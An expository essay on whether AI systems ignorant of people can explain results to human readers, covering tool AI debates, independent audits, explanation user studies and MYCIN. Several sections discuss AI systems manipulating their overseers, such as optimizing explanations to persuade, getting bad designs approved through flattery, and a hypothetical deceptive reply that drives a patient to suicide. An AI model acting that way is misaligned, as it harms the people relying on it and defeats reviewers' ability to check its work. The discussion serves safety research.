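# Whether a system must model human understanding to explain its results to people

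## The question, and the kinds of knowledge about readers it involves

Several AI safety proposals call for building an advanced AI system that is expert in a technical subject, such as chemistry or mathematics, but knows little or nothing about people. Supporters hope this ignorance would make the system worse at deceiving people. But people would still have to read its results, decide whether to believe them, and act on them. A person explaining something usually has some idea of what the listener already knows. It is unclear how much of that knowledge a system can lack before its results become useless to the people who asked for them.

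Suppose a chemist wants to make a new drug-like molecule and asks a retrosynthesis planner for a route. The planner, trained only on reaction data, works backwards from the target, one reaction at a time, until every remaining compound can be bought from a supplier. It returns seven steps, each a line of text that encodes the molecules going into a reaction. The chemist has to decide whether to spend weeks in the laboratory on them.

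She has reason to hesitate. Sadowski, Radusinović and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Retrosynthesis*, report that generative planners produce nonsensical routes and that assessing a route reliably takes a long time. To evaluate their own planner, they had expert chemists review its reactions. *RetroPlanner* (2026) also presents its routes as suggestions that need expert review and an experiment. The chemist would want to follow the electrons through each step, using curved-arrow notation, and see whether the intermediate compounds can form. According to *Teaching Language Models Mechanistic Explainability Through MechSMILES* (2025), current planners do none of this reasoning. She would also weigh cost, safety, length and the supply of starting materials, which often conflict, as *Bridging Chemists and AI* (2026) notes. Earlier models gave only a string of reactants, but some newer planners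 give more detail. *RetroDFM-R* (2025) describes one that writes out where it proposes to break the molecule and by what type of reaction. That planner is a language model, though, and language models learn from a great deal of human writing, while the planner in the example learned from none.

The chemist is the reader, the person who receives a system's output and must understand it, check it or act on it. Her planner is a domain-restricted system, meaning that its developers built or trained it with knowledge of one subject and little about people. An explanation is output meant to make a reader understand why a result holds or how the system reached it. Legibility is how easily a person can follow an output. A fluent rationale for a reaction that will never work is legible even though it is wrong. Checkability is how reliably a reader or a program can tell a correct output from an incorrect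 one.

### Two proposals for systems ignorant of people

A human model is information inside a system about how people think, judge, read or react. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant urge more work on systems designed without human models, chiefly because people could then audit the output independently. In an independent audit, people check the output against a standard that the system had no information about and could not fit its output to.

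Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described an early version of such a design in *Behaviorist genie*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" for an AI that carries out limited tasks its user sets. A behaviorist genie is one that models minds in no more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, whose members avoided talk of inner mental life. Such an AI could still be extremely good with material objects and technology. Its designers would hope to avoid several dangers, including that the AI might manipulate its programmers or simulate people in such detail that the simulations are themselves sapient.

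Arbital's ban allows human models that are clearly too simple to be sapient. The entry also suggests that the AI might have a somewhat better model of its programmers' intentions, though one still too poor to manipulate them with. These exceptions could allow a little knowledge of the reader, but the entry doesn't specify how much. According to the entry, designers would need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model anything humans have partly affected, a category that covers nearly everything a chemist handles.

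Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in a comment on Arbital that the idea is improbable. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubted that it makes the problem much easier, because if a system went wrong once it started thinking about people, that would be a sign of a deeper fault likely to cause harm in another way. These are reasons not to build such a system, but they don't address whether it could explain its work if it were built.

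The second proposal is STEM AI, which Hubinger (2020) describes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting what a trained network is computing) to make sure that it is not modeling anything outside those problems. Hubinger notes that such a model might still create another model that does. He also says STEM AI is the only one of the eleven proposals that cannot help with research on aligning later systems, because its safety comes from not modeling people at all. He still thinks the benefits could be very large, for example in protein folding. He judges every proposal on two questions about alignment and two about competitiveness, none of which is directly about whether people could read the answers.

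### What the reader needs from the system

"Explaining itself" covers several jobs, and a system could be good at one and hopeless at another.

The narrowest task is explaining a result. When the chemist asks why step four should work, the planner answers with a reaction mechanism. The mechanism describes only how electrons move, so the planner needs no information about her beyond the assumption that she can read its arrows.

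Choosing the level of detail is harder. Explaining the complete mechanism of all seven steps might hide the one step that deserves suspicion. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of social science research on explanation, connects this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, one of which is to be as informative as the exchange requires and no more. Extra detail can distort people's judgments. In an experiment Miller reports, Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger told people that a student spent either 3 or 31 hours a week studying and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about the student raised the prediction for the 3-hour student and lowered it for the 31-hour one. The participants seem to have assumed that everything they were told was relevant.

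Another kind of knowledge is how readers might misread an explanation. If the planner lists hazards for steps two and five, the chemist may conclude that step four is safe, when the planner had no hazard data for it. She may also mistake a confidence score of 0.9 for a predicted yield of 90 per cent. Pragmatic inference is working out what a speaker meant from the words, the context and what else the speaker could have said. Readers do this with machine output too, even when nobody meant anything by an omission. Miller therefore asks designers to consider what people could infer from an explanation, correctly or incorrectly.

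When a system follows instructions, communication runs the other way, from the reader to the system. A chemist who asks for "a cheap route" may mean cheap in reagents or in labour, and she will not add that the route should not release toxic gas into the room. *Synthelite* (Nguyen, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that chemists can steer in ordinary language, and reports success rates of up to 95 per cent on tasks where the user specified the strategy or the starting material. The planner is a language model and can draw on what it has learned of human usage. A planner without that knowledge would need its task in exact terms, which people find hard to write.

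### Kinds of knowledge about readers

These jobs draw on knowledge that ranges from the contents of a textbook to the contents of one person's head.

- Conventions of language and notation. Chemists read a curved arrow as the movement of an electron pair. A system can follow the convention without representing anybody's beliefs.
- Types of audience. A student needs to hear why a protecting group is there, and a process chemist does not. This is knowledge about categories of people, and two or three categories may be enough.
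- What one individual knows. This chemist ran step two last month and has never used the catalyst in step five. The part of a human model that describes the particular person being addressed, what they know and what they want, is a user model.
- How people form beliefs and are persuaded. Tetlock and Boettger's result belongs here, along with everything else psychologists have learned about what makes a claim convincing.

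A system can combine several of these kinds of knowledge. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, a program from the early 1990s that explained complex principles through dialogue, recorded what its user knew about the topic and separately estimated their level of expertise. It drew both from the user's answers to questions such as "Do you know X?" and from their requests for clarification. Miller considers EDGE a model worth revisiting, but notes that the evidence for it was anecdotal and came from a small number of people.

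Knowledge of persuasion is the awkward item on the list. In experiments by Tania Lombrozo, which Miller's survey also covers, people tended to explain a patient's symptoms by one disease even when a combination of diseases was more probable. The preference weakened but didn't disappear when they were told how common each disease was. Miller concludes from such findings that when the aim is to build trust, an explaining system should weigh simplicity, generality and coherence alongside likelihood, or even above it. A planner built on that advice might give the chemist a simpler reason instead of a more likely one, and she would trust it more. This is close to what the behaviorist genie's designers want to prevent. The risk is much smaller with a planner that only has knowledge of what a curved arrow means.

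### Where the knowledge can sit

Somebody or something has to know about the reader, but it need not be the system that found the result.

Knowledge about readers is most obviously found in the system itself, as in EDGE. Developers can also put it there without planning to. Some have trained programs to score synthesis routes by treating routes from patents as the ones experts approve of. *Bridging Chemists and AI* warns that such a program may learn what a patent route looks like and miss the reasoning chemists use. It proposes training on experts' evaluations instead, including how they settle trade-offs between conflicting aims. The resulting program contains a human model even though it deals only with chemistry.

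Another place is an interface model, a separate model that turns another system's output or internal state into something people can read. *Teaching Language Models Mechanistic Explainability Through MechSMILES* comes close to this. Its models take a reaction proposed by another program and reconstruct a mechanism for it in a text format that people can read. Chemists can then see a mechanism without any change to the program that proposed the reaction. But the mechanism explains why the reaction could work, which may not be why the program proposed it.

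Designers can also build knowledge about readers into a fixed format. They might require every step to include a mechanism, conditions and a confidence score, and print what the score measures beside it. The designers have already thought about the chemists, so the planner only has to fill in the fields. The strictest format is a formal language, such as a proof checker's, with exact rules that let a program check the output. Miller's survey contains a hint that fixed formats may prevent some misreadings. When Tetlock and his colleagues told participants that the facts about the student had been picked at random, the irrelevant ones stopped affecting the predictions. Readers who know that a field always appears, relevant or not, have similar grounds for reading nothing into its presence, though nobody in that experiment was reading machine output.

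Yudkowsky's later thinking leans the same way. A list of design principles from his fiction, which a reader reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, includes both a ban on modelling other minds in predictive detail and a requirement for "conceptual legibility", meaning that the machine should think in concepts that have short descriptions in its operators' language. The alternative, which the list describes as obviously dangerous, is a machine that has an inscrutable plan and sends its operators words chosen to put their brains into a state defined as "understanding". On this view, the safest approach is for people to read the plan directly, without the machine composing an explanation. The machine's builders would have to know the operators' concepts well enough to design its thinking around them.

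Finally, the system can rely on the reader to know what she needs explained and to ask follow-up questions. Miller's first major finding is that people want contrastive explanations, meaning they want to know why one thing happened rather than some other thing they had in mind. If the chemist asks why the planner chose this reagent over a cheaper one, she has supplied the contrast herself, and the planner needs only chemistry to compare the two. This works as long as she notices that something is unclear, but she won't ask if she has misread the explanation and believes she understands it.

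### Miller's case for a theory of mind

Miller writes that social explanation, which takes place between two parties in conversation, also requires a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others. He builds on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who observed that explaining always involves someone explaining something to someone. Hilton separated two stages. The explainer first works out the cause, then presents it to fill a gap in the listener's knowledge. An event usually has many causes, and the explainer must select one or two. Which ones are worth mentioning depends on what the listener already believes. An explainer with no idea of those beliefs, such as a chemistry-only planner, has no basis for choosing, even if it has worked out the causes perfectly.

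The best experimental support comes from Ben Slugoski and colleagues. They gave participants a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to a partner. Some participants believed that the partner already knew about George's character, others that the partner knew the circumstances of the fight, and the rest that the partner knew neither. Participants picked causes that they thought the partner had not heard. The experiment shows how people explain, but as Miller describes it, it did not test how much worse a partner fares with an untailored explanation, which is what one would want to know for the planner.

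Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020) formalize the argument in logic in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*. In their example, a floor is wet because it rained and the roof has a hole. Bob knows about the hole but slept through the rain, while Tom saw the rain but doesn't know about the hole. Mary therefore explains the wet floor to Bob by telling him that it rained, and to Tom by telling him about the hole. Under their definition, a statement α explains a fact β to a listener if, after revising their beliefs by α, the listener believes β and their beliefs are still consistent. Shvo and colleagues consider the quality of explanations separately. Under this definition alone, α doesn't have to be true, so an explainer that aims only at the listener's state of belief could succeed with a falsehood.

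Shvo and colleagues also prove that an explainer can skip modelling the listener if the two hold the same beliefs and would continue to do so after any sequence of new information. Whatever explains a fact to one then explains it to the other, so the explainer can rely on its own beliefs. Two chemists with the same training come close to this when they discuss a reaction. But the condition is very strong, because it covers every belief that the formal language can express. They do not offer the weaker version that a domain-restricted system would need, in which agreement about chemistry is enough for explanations about chemistry.

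Miller's detailed claims are also weaker than his headline claim. He is concerned more with everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened than with scientific explanations, and he grants that his recommendations will not be feasible for every application. At a minimum, he wants a system in dialogue to keep track of what it has already explained, which he counts as a simple model of the other party. A planner could do this with a log of its earlier answers. He also has fuller models in mind, covering a person's current beliefs, their capabilities and even their understanding of the machine, but he says only that a system "can exploit" these if it has them.

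## The argument that a system ignorant of people is easier to trust

Supporters of systems ignorant of people argue that when such a system's output looks right, the reader has better grounds for believing it is right. Miller treats a model of the listener as an advantage for an explaining system, but a system that can predict which words will help the chemist understand a route can also predict which words will make her approve it. Until she goes into the laboratory, her judgment is the only check on the route.

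### A planner that ends in a report

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was looking into the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its staff worried about very capable AI systems that would act in the world to achieve a goal. Karnofsky had in mind a system more like Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. He discussed the idea by email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, and they published the correspondence (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

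One email contains a sketch of such a planner in a few lines of code. The program builds a scoring function from the user's request, predicts the outcome of every possible action from a fixed body of data, and keeps the action with the highest score. Karnofsky described the last line, `report($leading_action)`, as an interface that breaks the action into its parts and displays predictions for different times and conditions. He thought only the prediction function would need abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn named the prediction function rather than the report.

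Tallinn wondered how much the planner would know about people. He suspected that it would be safe only if it fell well below human level in some crucial ability, such as programming or predicting human behaviour. Karnofsky did not accept that his planner had to be so narrow. Its first step required a human-quality grasp of what the user was asking for. The planner would therefore need a model of the user to take instructions, but the sketch doesn't mention using one to write the report.

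Karnofsky made the case to a wider audience in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), where he called such a system a tool. A tool calculates which action would do best on some measure, then gives the user a readable summary that includes the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. But since its instructions don't include maximizing anything, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick people when displaying its results.

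In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky counted four "magical" components in the sketch, meaning ones that nobody had explained how to build. One was the function that explains the result to the user. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, tells you to move a pawn or lose the game, the true explanation is a search tree with billions of sequences of moves. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, people may be unable to verify for themselves even that the protein will fold as predicted. Yudkowsky expected that after taking a dozen answers on faith, the designers would make understandability part of the program's goal, which he thought would cause new problems.

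The program would then be searching through possible explanations as well as possible plans. Write b(e) for the beliefs that a user would have after reading explanation e, and S for a score that the designers give to those beliefs. The program outputs

e* = argmax S(b(e)),

which is the explanation with the highest score. Computing b(e) means predicting how the user will react to each candidate explanation, so the user's mind becomes one of the things the program is trying to steer. Karnofsky's report has a simpler form, e = f(plan), where f is a fixed procedure that treats a given plan in the same way whoever is reading.

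Yudkowsky considered several choices of S. One of his commenters gave an example of what could go wrong if S rewards accurate beliefs. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program replies that the patient will certainly die soon, having predicted that this news will lead the patient to suicide. The suicide would make the reply accurate and end the disease at no cost. If S rewards a good final outcome instead, the program might tell the user something false because believing it would bring that outcome about. If S rewards the user's happiness, the program has a reason to talk the user into taking drugs. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any particular failure was certain, and the examples assume a program that searches very widely and a score that leaves out most of what people care about. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists, among the unsolved problems for a limited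 AI, how to explain things to programmers without putting the programmers inside an argmax.

Karnofsky replied in the comments that the program could print its plan with a fixed algorithm that doesn't try to maximize a score, and use another to answer questions such as "What will be its effect on ___?" As a test case he used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky thought AIXI was a hopeless candidate because it combines predictions from an enormous set of programs. These might represent the world as atoms, cellular automata or anything else, so the printing algorithm would have nothing recognizable to print. He allowed that someone might build a planner whose plans people could read even though no part of it reasoned about what people understand, but he expected this to be hard.

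He also objected, independently of AIXI, that someone who asks about a plan's effects wants to hear about the ones they care about. If one of two plans for getting a grandmother out of a burning house destroys her music collection, a program with no information that people value music may not mention the difference, while a program that lists every consequence will never finish. This is close to Hilton's point that an explainer has to select from many causes, but here the selection depends on the listener's values as well as their beliefs.

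Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't work the way his mind does either. A dump of its calculations would mean nothing to him, but he can get what he needs from the route map, and software developers had built interfaces like it many times. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to work out why it recommended what it did. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good interfaces for working that out, but neither man produced evidence.

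Google Maps is a favourable example because drivers already think in roads, junctions and minutes, so one fixed format suits them all. A retrosynthesis planner is similar, since chemists already think in reactions. But shared notation is not always enough. Any chess player can read each line of Deep Blue's search tree, but the tree has billions of lines, so it is useless as an explanation. A fixed report works when the result is short and in the reader's terms, or when the designers can say in advance which parts matter.

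### The independent audit

Kumar and Garrabrant's 2019 argument is about how much a person learns from seeing that an output looks good. It applies whether or not the program is trying to mislead anyone.

*Thoughts on Human Models* describes a hypothetical AI system that designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its developers aren't sure it is safe, so they run it in isolation on data from an invented city, then on stranger invented data to see whether it can handle them. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other supporting evidence. The developers must then decide whether to run the system on the real city's data and build the network it proposes.

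Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more if the system had no human model. They distinguish what people really want from the procedures people use to evaluate it, such as approving whatever looks good after a limited time for thought. Human models, in their sense, capture the procedures. A system that can predict the engineers' approval could earn it with a good network or with a bad one that happens to please them, and the bad one may be easier to design. A system that knows only about transit can't aim to please them, so if its design looks good, that is stronger evidence that it is good.

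Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to teaching to the test, a standard example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. A test score is a fair measure of what a student knows if she studied the material, but if she practised on past tests, it mainly shows that she can pass tests, and the higher it is, the less it shows about her knowledge of the material. They explain the problem using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. When a system uses a human model, its outputs share more information with the judgment people will use to check them, so the check is less independent.

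Even if a system is ignorant of people, its engineers may end up with a version whose flaws they can't see, because each time they spot a flaw they will debug the system and try again. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization. They worry more about a search inside the system itself, which applies stronger and more frequent pressure.

They also concede that transit is a difficult case for a system ignorant of people, because the task is hard to specify without some model of the passengers. Abstract puzzles also carry traces of the people who set them. But knowing where passengers want to go is different from knowing what will convince an engineer, and only the second kind of knowledge directly undermines the audit. A system given only the passengers' travel patterns would keep most of the benefit of ignorance, if its developers could be confident that it had not inferred more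 about people.

### The audit in numbers

As an invented example, suppose the transit system produces 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good. Because it has no model of the engineers, it presents its work clumsily, and they accept only 60 of the good designs. They also mistakenly accept 90 of the 900 bad ones. So 60 of the 150 accepted designs, or 40 per cent, are good.

If the system has a model of the engineers and uses it only to explain itself clearly, the engineers accept 90 of the good designs and still accept 90 bad ones, so half of what they accept is good. If the system also uses the model to make bad designs attractive, the engineers might accept 450 bad designs along with the 90 good ones, so that only 17 per cent of the accepted designs are good.

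| System | Good designs accepted (of 100) | Bad designs accepted (of 900) | Accepted designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model of the engineers | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Model used only for clarity | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Model that also flatters bad designs | 90 | 450 | 17% |

Before engineers review a design, the odds that it is good are 1 to 9. By Bayes' theorem, their acceptance multiplies those odds by the rate at which they accept good designs divided by the rate at which they accept bad ones. This ratio is 6 for the ignorant system (60 per cent over 10 per cent), 9 for the clear one and 1.8 for the flattering one.

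A small amount of flattery can cancel the benefit of much clearer explanations. If the engineers accept 90 per cent of the good designs, the ratio drops back to 6 once they accept 15 per cent of the bad ones, or 135 of the 900 instead of 90. Those 45 extra mistakes would make an accepted design no more reliable than one from the ignorant system. The engineers would still have found 30 more good designs, which matters if good designs are rare and bad ones are easy to discard, but matters much less if they are about to dig tunnels.

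Supporters of an ignorant system face the problem that the engineers cannot easily tell whether they are in the second row of the table or the third. Every design the engineers accept looks convincing to them in either case. They would notice that they were accepting 54 per cent of the designs instead of 18 per cent, but they might conclude that the system had become better at transit. To find out, they would need a test that doesn't rely on their own impressions. The chemist has such a test, because she can run ten accepted routes in the laboratory and see whether about five work or only about two.

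Opponents can point out that, in the table, the engineers reject 40 of the 100 good designs because nobody explained them properly. A system that models the engineers and uses the model honestly does at least as well in every column. The table also assumes that all the systems are equally good at designing transit. Kumar and Garrabrant list this as a difficulty, since modelling people may be the best way to perform well on some tasks. If the ignorant system produced only 50 good designs in 1,000, the engineers would accept 30 good designs and 95 bad ones, so 24 per cent of the accepted designs would be good.

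These numbers also complicate the appeal to mutual information. A system could predict the engineers' verdicts perfectly but use the predictions only to hold back designs they would reject. It would then show them 150 of the ignorant system's 1,000 designs, and they would approve every one. Their approval would add no information, because the system had already applied their standard, but 40 per cent of the approved designs would still be good, as before. The engineers would go wrong if they knew that 40 per cent of the designs they see are good and then counted their own approval as further evidence, which would raise their estimate to 80 per cent. They would also go wrong if the system started inventing bad designs that would pass. High mutual information is a sign that either of these could happen, but it doesn't distinguish a system that explains clearly from one that flatters the engineers.

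### Feedback on results and feedback on reasoning

Garrabrant later put more weight on this last difficulty. When he discussed human models with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, in 2021, his main reason for avoiding them was that people might be able to verify that a system wasn't using one. He thought that with enough work on tools for inspecting a system's internals, an overseer might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people. He had almost no hope of telling whether a system was modeling people to help them or to manipulate them. It may therefore be easier to confirm that a system belongs in the table's first row than to tell the second row from the third.

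Shah preferred to treat human modelling as a matter of degree. At first he held that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and hardly at all on whether people supply the training feedback. He thought a system could learn physics from human feedback without learning much about humans. Garrabrant objected that, in the training methods they were discussing, people also oversee how the system reasons. One such method is iterated amplification, in which a model learns from people who break hard problems into easier ones.

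They distinguished feedback on a system's results from feedback on its reasoning. If a system is graded only on its results, such as whether its prediction about a physical process comes true, the grade can be nearly independent of people. But unless somebody finds a standard for good reasoning that has nothing to do with humans, grades for reasoning will reflect what the graders find sensible, and the system will learn that too. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold, though he said he had made the number up. In sales or marketing, where the task already involves people heavily, he thought the increase might be 1 per cent. He acknowledged that he had not appreciated the point before the conversation.

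The argument applies directly to explanations, because they show a reader the system's reasoning. Developers who train a planner on chemists' ratings of its explanations are teaching it what chemists like to read. The explanations may become easier to follow, but the chemists' approval is then a less reliable check on the planner. Training a system on human approval can cause people to make more errors when they evaluate its work.

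Without feedback on its reasoning, the system would have to discover how to reason through something like an evolutionary process, and might end up reasoning in ways that people find alien. Garrabrant and Shah agreed that this risk is different in kind from the risk of manipulation. Shah thought a system restricted to science and engineering would be safer when it was only somewhat more capable than people. It worried him more at much higher levels of capability, because a system with goals of its own would have a reason to learn about people and could do so quickly. He would not have put resources into the approach. Garrabrant wasn't confident in it either, but he wasn't satisfied with any of the alternatives and wanted researchers to keep several options open.

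### How explanations affect trust

Researchers have measured real values for the rates in the table, which are how often people accept right and wrong answers from an AI system. Most of the recent experiments use language models, so they can't show how a system ignorant of people would compare. But they do show how well readers check a system's answers and what an explanation adds.

Older results were inconclusive. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers from the previous five years that tested explanations of machine-learning models on people. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood the model better, but had mixed effects on trust and on tested understanding, such as the ability to predict what the model would do. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) summarizes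 a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which reported that explanations made people agree more with an AI's recommendations whether or not the recommendations were correct. Research from that period mostly studied explanations that a system can produce without a model of the reader, such as highlighted parts of an image or scores for how much each input counted.

A longer explanation can raise people's trust in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues gave 301 people 40 questions each, with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers measured how well participants told right answers from wrong ones by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is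 no better than guessing. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities, which the participants never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word kind. The models in this study are old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), and most participants had no expertise in the subjects. Even so, the result counts against a simple form of the argument for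 ignorance, because the researchers had not asked the models to be persuasive and got the long explanations just by setting no limit on length. A chemistry-only planner that printed a page of mechanism for every step might gain unearned trust in the same way.

The remedy that Steyvers and colleagues tested doesn't need a model of the individual reader either. They used answers they had already collected to simulate a rule that shows "I am not sure" wording when the model's internal probability is low, "somewhat sure" when it is middling and "sure" when it is high. People's estimates then came closer to the models' real accuracy, and they told right answers from wrong ones better. Somebody had to know how people interpret "not sure", but the designers wrote that knowledge into the rule. The rule did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, since they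 could recognize a doubtful answer without knowing a better one.

Palod and colleagues ran an experiment that closely matches the worked example. They gave high-school graduates eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones from the language model DeepSeek R1 and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. The rates for wrong answers in this table are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy figures.

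| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 58% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 59% |

Palod and colleagues describe reasoning traces and one-sided arguments as persuasive but not informative. Their figures support a more favorable view, since the two formats increased acceptance of wrong answers by about two and five points but of right answers by about 15. People who saw only the answer were the least accurate group, and the answers they accepted were the most likely to be wrong. The researchers attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, which made it hard to judge an answer without an explanation. Presenting arguments for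 and against looks best, since it is the only format that noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers. But with only about a hundred wrong answers in each group, a gap of six points could easily be chance.

Even with arguments on both sides, participants accepted right answers only 1.4 times as often as wrong ones, whereas the imaginary engineers in the transit example accepted right answers 6 times as often without help. If one answer in ten were right, an answer the participants accepted would be right about 14 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent without an audit. An audit by readers who can't verify the work is close to worthless, and keeping the system ignorant of them would not make it much better. The argument for ignorance therefore holds only if the auditors know the subject.

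Some studies find that explanations have no effect on misplaced trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged claims with advice from an AI system. Some read explanations of its verdict, others read explanations of its uncertainty, and a third group read none. The researchers had expected the uncertainty explanations to help people decide when to disagree. Both groups given explanations reported using explanations in their decisions far more than the third group did, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed bad advice (p = 0.307). One participant described spotting errors in the system's logic by reading the explanations. Another found the AI contradictory and confused on some claims.

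The most favourable result comes from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares several ways of presenting a model's answers to people working on LSAT questions. When shown only the answer, people agreed with the model 62.5 per cent of the time when it was right, and reached the correct answer 27.5 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Adding the model's explanation raised these figures to 89.2 and 47.5 per cent. Explanations by experts raised them less, to 68.3 and 36.2 per cent. People with the model's explanations answered 72.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for the model alone. In the terms of the transit example, the explanations helped people both to accept good outputs and to escape bad ones.

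The results may differ from those on the science problems because readers can check an LSAT argument. An LSAT question tests reasoning about a printed passage, so someone who reads a bad argument can go back to the passage and see where it fails. Palod and colleagues chose their participants because they could not make this kind of check. Another study they summarize, by Kim and colleagues, fits this explanation. Explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on the wrong ones when they had sources to consult or could see that an explanation was inconsistent. A planner can cite the published reaction on which it based step four without knowing anything about the chemist who will look it up.

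## MYCIN: a medical program that explained itself by showing its rules

MYCIN explained its advice by citing the rules behind its conclusions. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built it at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on which bacteria were probably causing a patient's infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. It was an expert system, a program that applies knowledge its builders have collected by interviewing specialists. By 1979 it had about 450 rules. It had no model of its user, so it would give a specialist and a first-year student the same answer to the same question.

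### How the rules produced explanations

Each rule links a few conditions to a conclusion. Rule 9, for example, applies when an organism is round and stains gram-negative in a standard laboratory test. It assigns a certainty of 0.8 to the conclusion that the organism is *Neisseria*, on a scale from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true).

MYCIN works backwards from a goal, a method called backward chaining. To identify an organism, it finds every rule with a conclusion about an organism's identity and tries each one. If a rule depends on a condition that hasn't been established, checking that condition becomes a new goal, and MYCIN looks for rules that could settle it. It can get some facts, such as the result of a stain, only by asking the doctor.

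MYCIN records every goal and rule it tries in a tree and uses this record to explain itself. When the program asks a question, the doctor can type WHY to see the rule that needs the answer. Typing WHY again shows the next rule up the tree, and so on to the main goal. Typing HOW shows the rules or answers further down the tree that established a condition. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session from the 1970s in which a doctor asks how the program established that an organism was gram-negative. MYCIN prints "You said so", followed by the number of the question the doctor had answered.

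MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the team realized that doctors could use it too if the rule appeared in English. The translation was easy because the team wrote all the rules with about 60 basic functions. Each function had an English template, and the program filled in the blanks. The designers also tried to anticipate every type of question a doctor might ask. They therefore built their knowledge of readers into a fixed format that was the same for everyone.

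### Three rules about steroids

William Clancey, a computer scientist who had joined the project in 1975, gives a longer example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article. MYCIN is looking for the cause of J. Smith's meningitis, and question 23 is whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times and gets three rules.

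- Rule 343: if Smith is not a compromised host, he is definitely not immunosuppressed.
- Rule 395: if he is not immunosuppressed, he has definitely not received corticosteroids.
- Rule 543: if he is receiving corticosteroids, and he has bacterial meningitis with only circumstantial evidence of the cause, the organism may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas*.

The doctor then answers no to question 23. MYCIN concludes that Smith has not had steroids, so rule 543 can't apply. If the doctor later asks how MYCIN determined that Smith has not had steroids, it cites rule 395 and question 23.

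These explanations accurately describe what the program did and are useful for checking it. A doctor who had herself prescribed steroids for Smith would see that rule 395 had caused the program's mistake. But none of the three rules includes the reason steroids point to *E. coli*, which is that they weaken the immune response and let bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. A specialist already knows this and needs only a reminder of the rule. This is close to the case Shvo and colleagues describe, where an explainer can skip modelling a listener who shares its beliefs.

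The program also interpreted WHY only as "Why do you want this information?", never as "Why is this rule true?" or "Why are you asking this now?" Randall Davis, who developed the WHY and HOW commands, had pointed out in 1976 that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer the other two questions.

### What students could not learn from the rules

Clancey built GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. The student plays the doctor, asks for information about a patient and proposes a diagnosis, while GUIDON compares the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's. Clancey had expected to reuse MYCIN's explanations with few changes, and he was surprised by how little they helped students.

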